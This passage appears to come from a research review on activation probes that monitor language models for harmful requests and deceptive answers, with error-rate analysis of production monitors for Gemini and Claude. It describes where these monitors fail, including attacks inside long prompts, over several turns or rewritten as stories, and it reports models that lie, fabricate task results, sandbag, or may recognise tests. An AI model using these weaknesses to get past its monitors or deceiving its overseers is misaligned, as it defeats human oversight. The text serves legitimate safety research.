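| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 66 | 48 |

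Other developers had modified the Llama and the smaller Qwen to refuse less, but the three unmodified models show the same pattern. Schwarz tested the other 380 pairs as three separate sets, and AUROC also fell by between 0.165 and 0.344 in every model.

At the transferred thresholds, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests but at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues wrote to look unsafe. A developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have missed this problem. XSTest may be easy for these probes because its questions differ in style from AdvBench's commands.

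Moving the threshold removes only some of the errors. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss and false alarm rates was still between 23% and 33%. Under the normal model, the lowest possible average is Φ(−d′/2), which is between 22% and 35% for the matched d′ values in the table. The overlap between the groups is therefore enough to explain the remaining errors.

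Within a pair, the harmful request usually did score higher, in 58 of the 70 pairs for Llama and 65 for three of the other models. Comparing the two members of a pair cancels whatever they have in common, such as the topic. Let g be the gap between the group means, τ² the variance of the part of the score that the members share, and ω² the variance of the rest. Under the normal model,

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(g / √(2ω²))

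AUROC = Φ(g / √(2(τ² + ω²)))

Solving these equations gives a τ² of about 69% of the total variance for Llama and about 46% for Qwen 2.5 32B. These estimates are rough because there are only 70 pairs, but they suggest that much of the variation in a "harm" score comes from the subject of the request.

Schwarz also trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations. At their own transferred thresholds, these classifiers made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked the requests somewhat better than the difference in means did, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.89.

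### Classifiers that see only words

Word counts alone can produce much of the separation between harmful and benign requests on the broad test. Schwarz's classifier based on words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.976, and one based on short strings of characters had 0.987. On the matched pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than guessing. The activation probes scored 0.70 to 0.86 on the same pairs, so they had learned something from AdvBench and Alpaca that these two classifiers had not.

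The comparison changed when Schwarz trained the classifiers on some of the 70 matched pairs and tested them on the others. Both text classifiers then reached about 0.955. Language models had drafted the pairs, and the legitimate requests evidently contain recognisable wording that matching by topic does not remove, perhaps phrases that mention research or authorisation.

The matching is also open to dispute. Schwarz used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the pairs. The model's judgments agreed with his harmful or harmless label for 94% of the individual requests, but it rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form. No second person labelled the requests. Dropping every pair with a disputed label changed AUROC by at most 0.023.

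### What recovers when the training data change

Logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks separated the matched requests well once trained on matched labels. In three of the models, their AUROC on held-out pairs was between 0.980 and 0.995 (d′ between 2.9 and 3.6). When Schwarz applied these classifiers to two of the other sets of pairs, AUROC was still between 0.930 and 0.982.

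The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, but the direction derived from AdvBench and Alpaca limited the separation. A small d′ from a probe trained on broad data is weak evidence that a model cannot distinguish harmful from legitimate requests.

However, the recovery could partly come from the wording cues that the text classifiers found. Schwarz found that adding activation-based predictions to those of a text-only classifier gave no measurable improvement on the 70 pairs.

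Another of his experiments gives better evidence because its probes were not trained on the matched pairs. He computed a whitened difference in means from a separate collection of 4,082 labelled requests in 43 categories. The resulting direction ranked the harmful request higher in all 70 pairs, with an AUROC between 0.945 and 0.974. He changed the training data, token positions and prompt format from those of the original probes, as well as the whitening, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

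Ranking the requests well still did not produce a usable threshold. With thresholds set on the separate collection, the whitened probes and a related method caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs but also blocked 13% to 26% of the legitimate ones. On the other three sets of pairs, they blocked only 5% to 14% of the legitimate requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones.

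A model can also distinguish harmful from benign requests that a probe on its activations confuses. Schwarz gave Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs and asked which was harmful. The model identified the harmful request in 144 pairs regardless of which request came first, while the original probe's AUROC on the same requests was 0.824. The model's task was easier because it could directly compare two requests on the same topic.

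### A signal that reverses

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured a signal that needs no trained probe. They passed activations from a middle layer directly to the model's output step to get a provisional prediction of the next token. They then computed the prediction's entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. For two of the three models, their best score was the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

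The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. AUROC for separating them from two sets of ordinary benign prompts averaged 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, so this separation does not depend on safety training.

The average AUROCs fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44 when Nikolenko and colleagues used benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in style. They attribute the fall to overlap between the groups, but complete overlap would give 0.5. Lower values mean the benign prompts tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. For Llama on StrongREJECT, AUROC was 0.09, so the benign prompt scored as more harmful in 91% of harmful-benign pairs. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether its meaning is harmful.

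Difficult benign prompts can therefore bring the groups closer together, as in Schwarz's experiments, or show that a score was measuring something other than intended. An AUROC of 0.94 against ordinary prompts is compatible with either result.

### When one request in 1,000 is harmful

Benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but harmful requests are rare in ordinary use. Let π be the share of requests that are harmful. Among the requests that a filter flags, the share that are harmful is

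precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)FA)

where H is the hit rate and FA the false alarm rate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. The table assumes normal scores with equal spreads.

| d′ | False alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 372 | 9,990 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 750 | 9,990 | 7% |
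| 4 | 1% | 953 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 138 | 999 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 464 | 999 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 819 | 999 | 45% |

Even with d′ = 4 and a 1% false alarm rate, more than nine in ten flagged requests are benign. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% makes flags much more reliable, but a filter with d′ = 2 then misses 86% of harmful requests.

An average false alarm rate also doesn't show how false alarms are distributed across users. Suppose 1% of benign requests resemble the legitimate requests in Schwarz's pairs, and a filter blocks 69% of these but only 0.1% of all other benign requests. Its overall false alarm rate is 0.8%, which may look acceptable. But 87% of the false alarms fall on that 1% of requests, and people doing legitimate work on sensitive topics would find the system nearly unusable.

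### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes for Gemini on several kinds of traffic. In the table, the "average" probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. The windowed probe computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and takes the highest. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request, for comparison.

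| | Average | Attention | Windowed | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Benign cybersecurity requests | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
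| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The measured separation also depends on the benign comparison group. With the same short attacks as the harmful group and the same threshold, the windowed probe's error rates imply a d′ of 3.8 against ordinary coding requests and 2.9 against benign cybersecurity requests.

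A probe that averaged its scores across all tokens failed on very long prompts. The long prompts in this test were mostly computer code, and the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A harmful request of 90 tokens would make up one ten-thousandth of such a prompt, so it would hardly change the average. Taking the highest score instead causes false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. A linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of benign conversations about cybersecurity.

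Kramár and colleagues trained the windowed probe only on short prompts, but it still reduced both kinds of error. Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed it, cutting its misses on them to 1.3%, but this training took 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of two error rates on a validation set of short prompts. The false alarm rate on ordinary requests has ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. Because these are rates, not counts, the weighting is less tolerant of missed attacks than it seems. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a single missed attack adds about as much to the sum as 100 false alarms.

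At that base rate, the windowed probe would catch 914 of the 1,000 short attacks in a million requests and flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only 12% of its flags would be correct. This is a reason to use the probe as a first stage. Kramár and colleagues used its output for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination passed on about 8% of cases and had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. They also say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

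### Probes for Claude

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe scores the model's reply as well as the user's request, so its performance depends on more than how well the activations separate harmful requests from benign ones.

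The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. About 1.4% of these attempts produced a harmful answer that the probe missed. The probe's miss rate on harmful answers alone could be higher, because the 1.4% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed for other reasons.

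The probe detected attacks nearly as well as a classifier built from a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5. Both had a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Matching two detectors' refusal rates on general conversation therefore does not make them equally usable for scientists.

Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than either did alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks correlated less with those of the small Claude classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Signal detection theory shows why this helps. If two scores have the same d′ and a correlation of r within each group, their average has

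d′ₐᵥₑᵣₐ₉ₑ = d′ × √(2/(1 + r))

If two scores each have d′ = 3, either one alone detects 46% of harmful items at a 0.1% false alarm rate. At the same rate, their average detects 53% if the correlation between them is r = 0.8, and 65% if r = 0.5.

In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the second classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted average of both scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, in which it scored exchanges alongside the live system. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

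That 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%. The figure does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. If one exchange in 1,000 had been harmful, the system would have missed at least half of the harmful exchanges, though requests for help with such weapons may well be much rarer.

The same threshold also produces different refusal rates on different traffic. Anthropic's earlier single-stage classifier, which likewise refused 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.038% of real traffic. The rate on real traffic could exceed the WildChat rate if more users started asking about chemistry or biology.

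Anthropic also monitors activations for signs that Claude itself is misbehaving. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), its interpretability team explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Some of Anthropic's current production monitors build on tools that, unlike the linear probes above, translate internal activity into words. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

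## Probing studies of honest and deceptive answers

Honest and deceptive answers are harder to label than benign and harmful requests, so a high AUROC is harder to interpret. A reader can usually tell from the wording of a request whether it is harmful, but to tell whether an answer is a lie, the reader also has to know what the model would say if it had no reason to lie.

### False statements, instructed lies and chosen lies

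A model may give a false answer by mistake, because a prompt told it to lie, or because it is lying for a purpose without being told to, such as hiding a failed task from a user. An instructed lie still contradicts what the model would normally say. A probe that does well on one kind of data might be detecting the falsehood, the instruction or the purpose, and the result does not show which.

Most of the studies below count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and they define the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when not under pressure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on the narrower category of strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone else believe something false in order to bring about some outcome.

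### Probes fitted on paired instructions

Marks and Tegmark (2023) derived a truth direction from true and false statements that the model only read. In the same year, Zou and colleagues fitted an honesty direction from paired instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. Each pair places the same true scientific statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful. At each token, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other, then finds the main direction of these differences. Because the statement is the same in both halves, its topic and wording largely cancel out and the effect of the instruction remains.

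Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used this contrast to build a detector. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which instruction came before each statement. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe could not learn from whether the statement was true. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

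Researchers tested the probe on replies in which a model had a reason to deceive. In the insider trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip, trades on it against company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. Other scenarios involved sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a safety test) and characters with an incentive to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging.

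Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration replies, although the method scores a reply by the average of its token scores. With the threshold set from these averages, recall on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

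Under the normal model, this correction lowers d′ from about 4.1 to 2.9. This d′ compares deceptive replies with replies to ordinary Alpaca instructions, which are the source of the 1%. It does not measure the distance between a lie and an honest answer in the same scenario.

### Transfer to other kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test whether such probes work more widely. It has 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instruction pairs performed near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

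*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several kinds of probe on four of the datasets. The table shows the results for activations from about a fifth of the way through Mistral Small 3.1.

| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | AUROC, probe trained on other data | AUROC, probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Makes a false claim about itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 1.00 |
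| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The last column overstates the effect of the training data, because those probes read a different token, one that comes after a follow-up question asking whether the previous reply was deceptive. But Natarajan and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B without a follow-up question. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, while the standard instruction-pair probe averaged 0.689.

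The wording of the instructions affects a probe's AUROC more than most other choices. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in AUROC to the instruction pair and 2.7% to the layer. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, and a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. They chose the better pair by comparing results on the test data, so 0.697 is probably somewhat too high.

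Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions, facts or logic, worked well on the others. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so a shared direction exists even though probes trained on narrower data miss it.

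They could predict how well a probe would transfer from a version of cosine similarity that takes the covariance of the test data into account:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Signal detection theory shows why it should work. Let Σ be the covariance within each group, D the largest separation that any linear score can reach on the test data, and w_B the whitened direction that reaches it. The separation along another direction w_A is then

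d′_A = D × cos_Σ(w_A, w_B)

If D is 4, an AUROC of 0.55 implies a correlation of only about 0.04. A probe for factual truth can therefore show almost no separation between sycophantic and honest answers even when another direction separates them nearly perfectly.

### A high AUROC with no lies caught

Al Zami and colleagues fitted an instruction-pair probe at the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on the knowledge-report dataset. AUROC was 0.936, but the probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca replies. (At layer 20, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.109, so it ranked most lies below honest answers.)

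A strict threshold explains only some of this failure. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.936 means a d′ of 2.15, so a threshold that flags 1% of the honest answers in the dataset should catch 43% of the lies, or about 60. The rest of the failure must be because the threshold was set on different text. Suppose scores for Alpaca replies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at 2.33. If honest answers in the dataset average −3 and lies average −0.85, with the same spread, AUROC is still 0.936, but fewer than one lie in 1,000 exceeds the threshold.

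Setting a new threshold for each dataset removes the effect of such a shift but not the overlap. Al Zami and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. The instruction-pair probe then caught 32% of Llama's lies. Their best direction, which came from contrasting deceptive with honest role-play characters, caught 47%. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies in any of the four models. A looser threshold would catch more, but if lies are rare, most of the flagged answers would then be honest.

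### What the probes respond to

In the knowledge-report dataset, 125 of Llama's 139 lies deny knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies and honest answers with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." For these replies, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779, which cuts d′ roughly in half, to 1.1.

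Even the 0.779 may not be entirely due to lying, because the identical replies follow different questions and the activations carry information about them. Among 1,000 random directions, the best 2.5% had an AUROC of at least 0.733.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction specifically for lies about knowledge. They wrote the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer, then subtracted the averages. On the identical replies, this direction reached 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, both above the range of random directions. It barely exceeded that range in Qwen and did not exceed it in Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

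Von Klinski and colleagues looked for other features that probes might confuse with lying. They had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated true answers given under the assistant prompt from false answers given under a character prompt with an AUROC of 0.862. When both kinds of answer were given under the character prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

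One likely reason is that the probe responds to disobedience. In the training pairs, a true statement obeys the instruction to be honest and disobeys the instruction to be dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with prompts such as a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually scored the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive than the wrong but obedient one.

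They then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples in which an instruction required the false answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character prompt and 1.000 on the obedience test. They had designed its training data with these tests in mind, so it could still fail on other confounds. In Gemma 4, a different probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound tests but only 0.171 on the character prompts.

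A reversed ranking also does not mean that the model no longer represents what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against drawing this conclusion from a truth probe fitted only on contexts in which the model follows its instructions, and recommends fitting the probe on deceptive contexts as well.

### Why reliable labels are scarce

Even with better probes, researchers would still have to decide which answers are lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

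Some false answers may be trained reflexes. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is not necessarily trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out whether it is, a researcher would have to change the model's evidence about the listener and see whether its behavior changes accordingly.

The model may also be playing a role. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. In one prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

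Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. If the prompt had changed its belief, the claim was an honest mistake.

MASK reports some evidence for its labels. When GPT-4o was asked about its earlier answer after the pressure was removed, it often admitted having lied. This shows that the model could still give the true answer, but a model that had only been playing a role would make the same admission.

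Wrong labels also limit the AUROC that any detector can reach. If a share a of the "lies" are really honest and a share b of the "honest" answers are really lies, independently of the scores, then

observed AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − ½)

Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's labels in the harm-pressure choice dataset. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. If it was always right, a perfect lie detector would score only about 0.77 against the original labels. Mislabelling may therefore be one reason even probes trained on this dataset reached only 0.75 in Mistral, though Cooney and colleagues did not check Mistral's labels.

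To get more reliable labels, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide various beliefs and behaviors, producing 13 modified models. One assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table compares these trained lies with lies the original models told because a prompt encouraged them to.

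| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The instruction-pair probe's 0.52 is about what the normal model predicts. Under that model, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. At a 1% false alarm rate, a probe with that d′ catches about 9% of lies and has a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The best threshold would give 0.68 but would flag about a third of honest answers.

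A language model that read the written reasoning did better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of its advantage arose because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues raise the related objection that if written reasoning is used for labels, any deception a model does not write down would be labeled honest.

### Awareness of being tested

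Models can often recognise an artificial scenario. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written various system prompts. It often named an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the model more likely to treat prompts as artificial, but probes provide similar evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that test and non-test contexts were linearly separable at some layers of every model it examined, though the models' outputs only partially reflected this distinction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concludes that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial.

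A direction could have a high AUROC for separating lies from honest answers even if it tracked only the model's awareness of being tested. Suppose prompts that look like tests score 3 standard deviations higher on the direction than ordinary prompts, and that 90% of the lies but only 10% of the honest answers come from test-like prompts. A randomly chosen lie would score above a randomly chosen honest answer 89% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.89.

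Taking lies and honest answers from the same scenario helps, but it may not be enough, because a model that lies mainly when it takes the scenario for fiction will still tend to lie when it is aware of being tested. A researcher would need to collect both lies and honest answers from prompts that the model takes for tests, do the same for prompts that it takes for real use, and measure the separation within each group. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during an evaluation and lie more subtly afterwards, though they knew of no study that had tested this for lie detectors.

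### Whether a small separation predicts lying under pressure

No published study appears to have measured the separation between honest and deceptive answers in several models and checked whether the models with the smallest separation lie most under pressure.

The theoretical case is also weaker than for refusal. A model has to represent the truth to lie about it, so a clear internal difference between honest and deceptive answers could accompany frequent lying as easily as rare lying. Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 open models, prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but this does not show whether those models lie less.

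Ying and colleagues provide the closest comparison between models. Probes for factual truth separated sycophantic from honest answers better in the base version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), and other research has found chat models to be more sycophantic. Smaller separation along the factual-truth direction therefore goes with more sycophantic lying. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored above 0.95 in the chat model, so its honest and sycophantic answers were well separated along another direction. Chat training also changes much else that could make a model agree with users.

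Within a single model, activations can predict which tasks will end in deception. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B tasks it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The model could report the problem or make up a result. Their detector compared activations from before the decisive step with those from earlier honest and deceptive runs. On 500 new runs, half of them deceptive, the detector's AUROC was 0.894, or 0.904 when they left out the last seven steps before the decision.

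Average AUROC rose from 0.51, about chance, after the model's first step to 0.80 after ten steps, although most of the detectors were near chance again at the eleventh. Li and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, so each task would normally have only one outcome, and the detectors' predictions may partly have reflected the kinds of task in which the model tends to deceive. The chance-level result after the first step suggests that the initial task description alone was not enough to predict the outcome.

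Like a margin, these scores predict the outcome of a single run. They do not show whether models with a larger average separation deceive less often.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the question, sampled again or added noise to the activations. The researchers hypothesize that deception occupies narrower regions of activation space. If so, deceptive answers may have smaller margins than honest ones, but a model that switches easily from lying to honesty won't necessarily switch easily from honesty to lying.

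## Comparisons between models: does separation track attack success?

For harmful requests, unlike deception, several groups have given each model a single internal score and compared it with the model's behavior. They mainly want to avoid generating and judging thousands of replies to jailbreaks every time a model is retrained. An internal score only requires the model to process a set of prompts. None of these scores is a plain d′, so a high correlation with safety does not necessarily support the idea that separation protects a model.

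### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, proposed the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which combines two older measures of how cleanly data fall into clusters. Let δ be the distance between the average safe activation and the average unsafe one, W the sum of squared distances from each activation to its own group's average, and n the number of prompts. For two groups of equal size, the Xie–Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) are

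XBI = W / (nδ²)

CHI = (n − 2) × nδ² / (4W)

A small XBI or a large CHI means that the groups are compact and far apart. The combined index is

AQI = λ/XBI + (1 − λ)CHI

with λ set to 0.5 by default. Borah and colleagues combine the two because they expect XBI to capture local compactness and CHI to capture overall separation. With only two groups, though, both depend on the same ratio, and CHI is always (n − 2)/4 times 1/XBI. AQI is therefore a single measure multiplied by a constant.

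AQI divides by the total spread in all directions, while d′ uses the spread along one direction, so a model can get a low AQI just because its activations vary a lot in ways unrelated to safety. In the earlier two-number example, with δ = (3, 4) and standard deviations of 1 and 4, 1/XBI is 25/17, or about 1.5. If activations had a third, independent number with a standard deviation of 10 and the same average in both groups, 1/XBI would fall to about 0.2, although the best linear score would separate the groups exactly as well as before.

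Before computing the index, Borah and colleagues take a weighted average of each prompt's activations across layers. The weights are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are trained to push safe and unsafe examples apart. In a 30-layer model, most of the weight went to layers 11 to 24.

They compared AQI with two automated judges of the models' replies. One, G-Eval, uses GPT-4 to rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. All the models were versions of Llama-2-7B. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

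| Condition | AQI | G-Eval | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on general conversations | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The DPO model again, tested with attack prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

AQI and G-Eval have a correlation of 0.99 across the four rows. But the last row repeats the first model with different prompts, so the table compares only three models. Two unrelated scores would put three models in the same order one time in six. Neither judge measures the attack success rate.

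In other tests, AQI and the judges' scores diverged. After Borah and colleagues trained the DPO model further on ordinary chat data, AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68, while G-Eval fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. They interpret the larger drop in AQI as an early warning. When they disguised unsafe requests with phrases such as "for educational use only", G-Eval rose from 0.32 to 0.81 and AQI from 0.34 to 0.42. They conclude that AQI detected a danger the judge missed. They therefore count both agreement and disagreement with the judges as evidence for AQI. Measuring whether the retrained model had become easier to jailbreak would have directly tested whether the drop in AQI was an early warning.

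Borah and colleagues also warn that AQI values are not comparable between model families, because architecture and training data affect the geometry of the activations. This rules out using the raw index to rank unrelated models by safety.

### Quiz questions and harmful instructions

Borah and colleagues computed AQI on their own dataset, LITMUS, which contains 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. The safe prompts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and most ask for a fact, such as who discovered penicillin. The unsafe prompts come from human preference data, moderation examples and a hate-speech test, and most ask for instructions (such as how to launder money), plans or insults. As with AdvBench and Alpaca, these differences could account for much of the separation, and Borah and colleagues acknowledge that wording or topic may produce spurious clusters.

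These differences in style raise AQI in every model, which makes its absolute level hard to interpret but doesn't explain why it fell after some kinds of training. *TERM* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a different signal, computed from attention weights in ten models. How well the signal separated harmful from benign prompts depended on whether the benign ones were school maths problems or harmless instructions. The entropy signal that Nikolenko and colleagues measured depended on the benign prompts in the same way.

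Much of the separation also exists before any safety training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared three chat models with their base models on the same harmful and benign prompts. AUROC was 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models (d_a of 2.3 to 2.8, assuming normal distributions) and 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models (d_a of 1.9 to 2.2). Differences in pretraining could therefore change a model's separation without changing how it was taught to respond to harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals while leaving separation high. In Llama models weakened this way, a probe fitted before the fine-tuning still had an AUROC of at least 0.892.

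### N-GLARE

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, tested a more elaborate score on more than 40 models. They used four kinds of conversation: benign ones, jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, direct requests for the same harmful things, and copies of the jailbreaks in which a standard refusal replaces each of the model's replies. They compute the score in four steps:

1. Just before each reply, record the activation at the last token and average it over a group of layers. The successive activations form a path.
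2. Find the main directions in which benign activations vary. Subtract the part of each activation h that these directions can reproduce, and call the remainder r. Then find the angle θ between r and the path's next step, using cos θ = (h_next − h) · r / (‖h_next − h‖ ‖r‖). An angle below 90° means that the conversation is moving further from the benign region.
3. Cut each path into slices from beginning to end. In each slice, compare the angles in two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap. The sum over the slices, averaged over the layer groups, is the Jensen–Shannon separability (JSS).
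4. Average two ratios. The first is JSS(jailbreak, benign) / JSS(direct request, benign). The second is the smallest JSS(jailbreak, refusal) in any slice divided by the largest.

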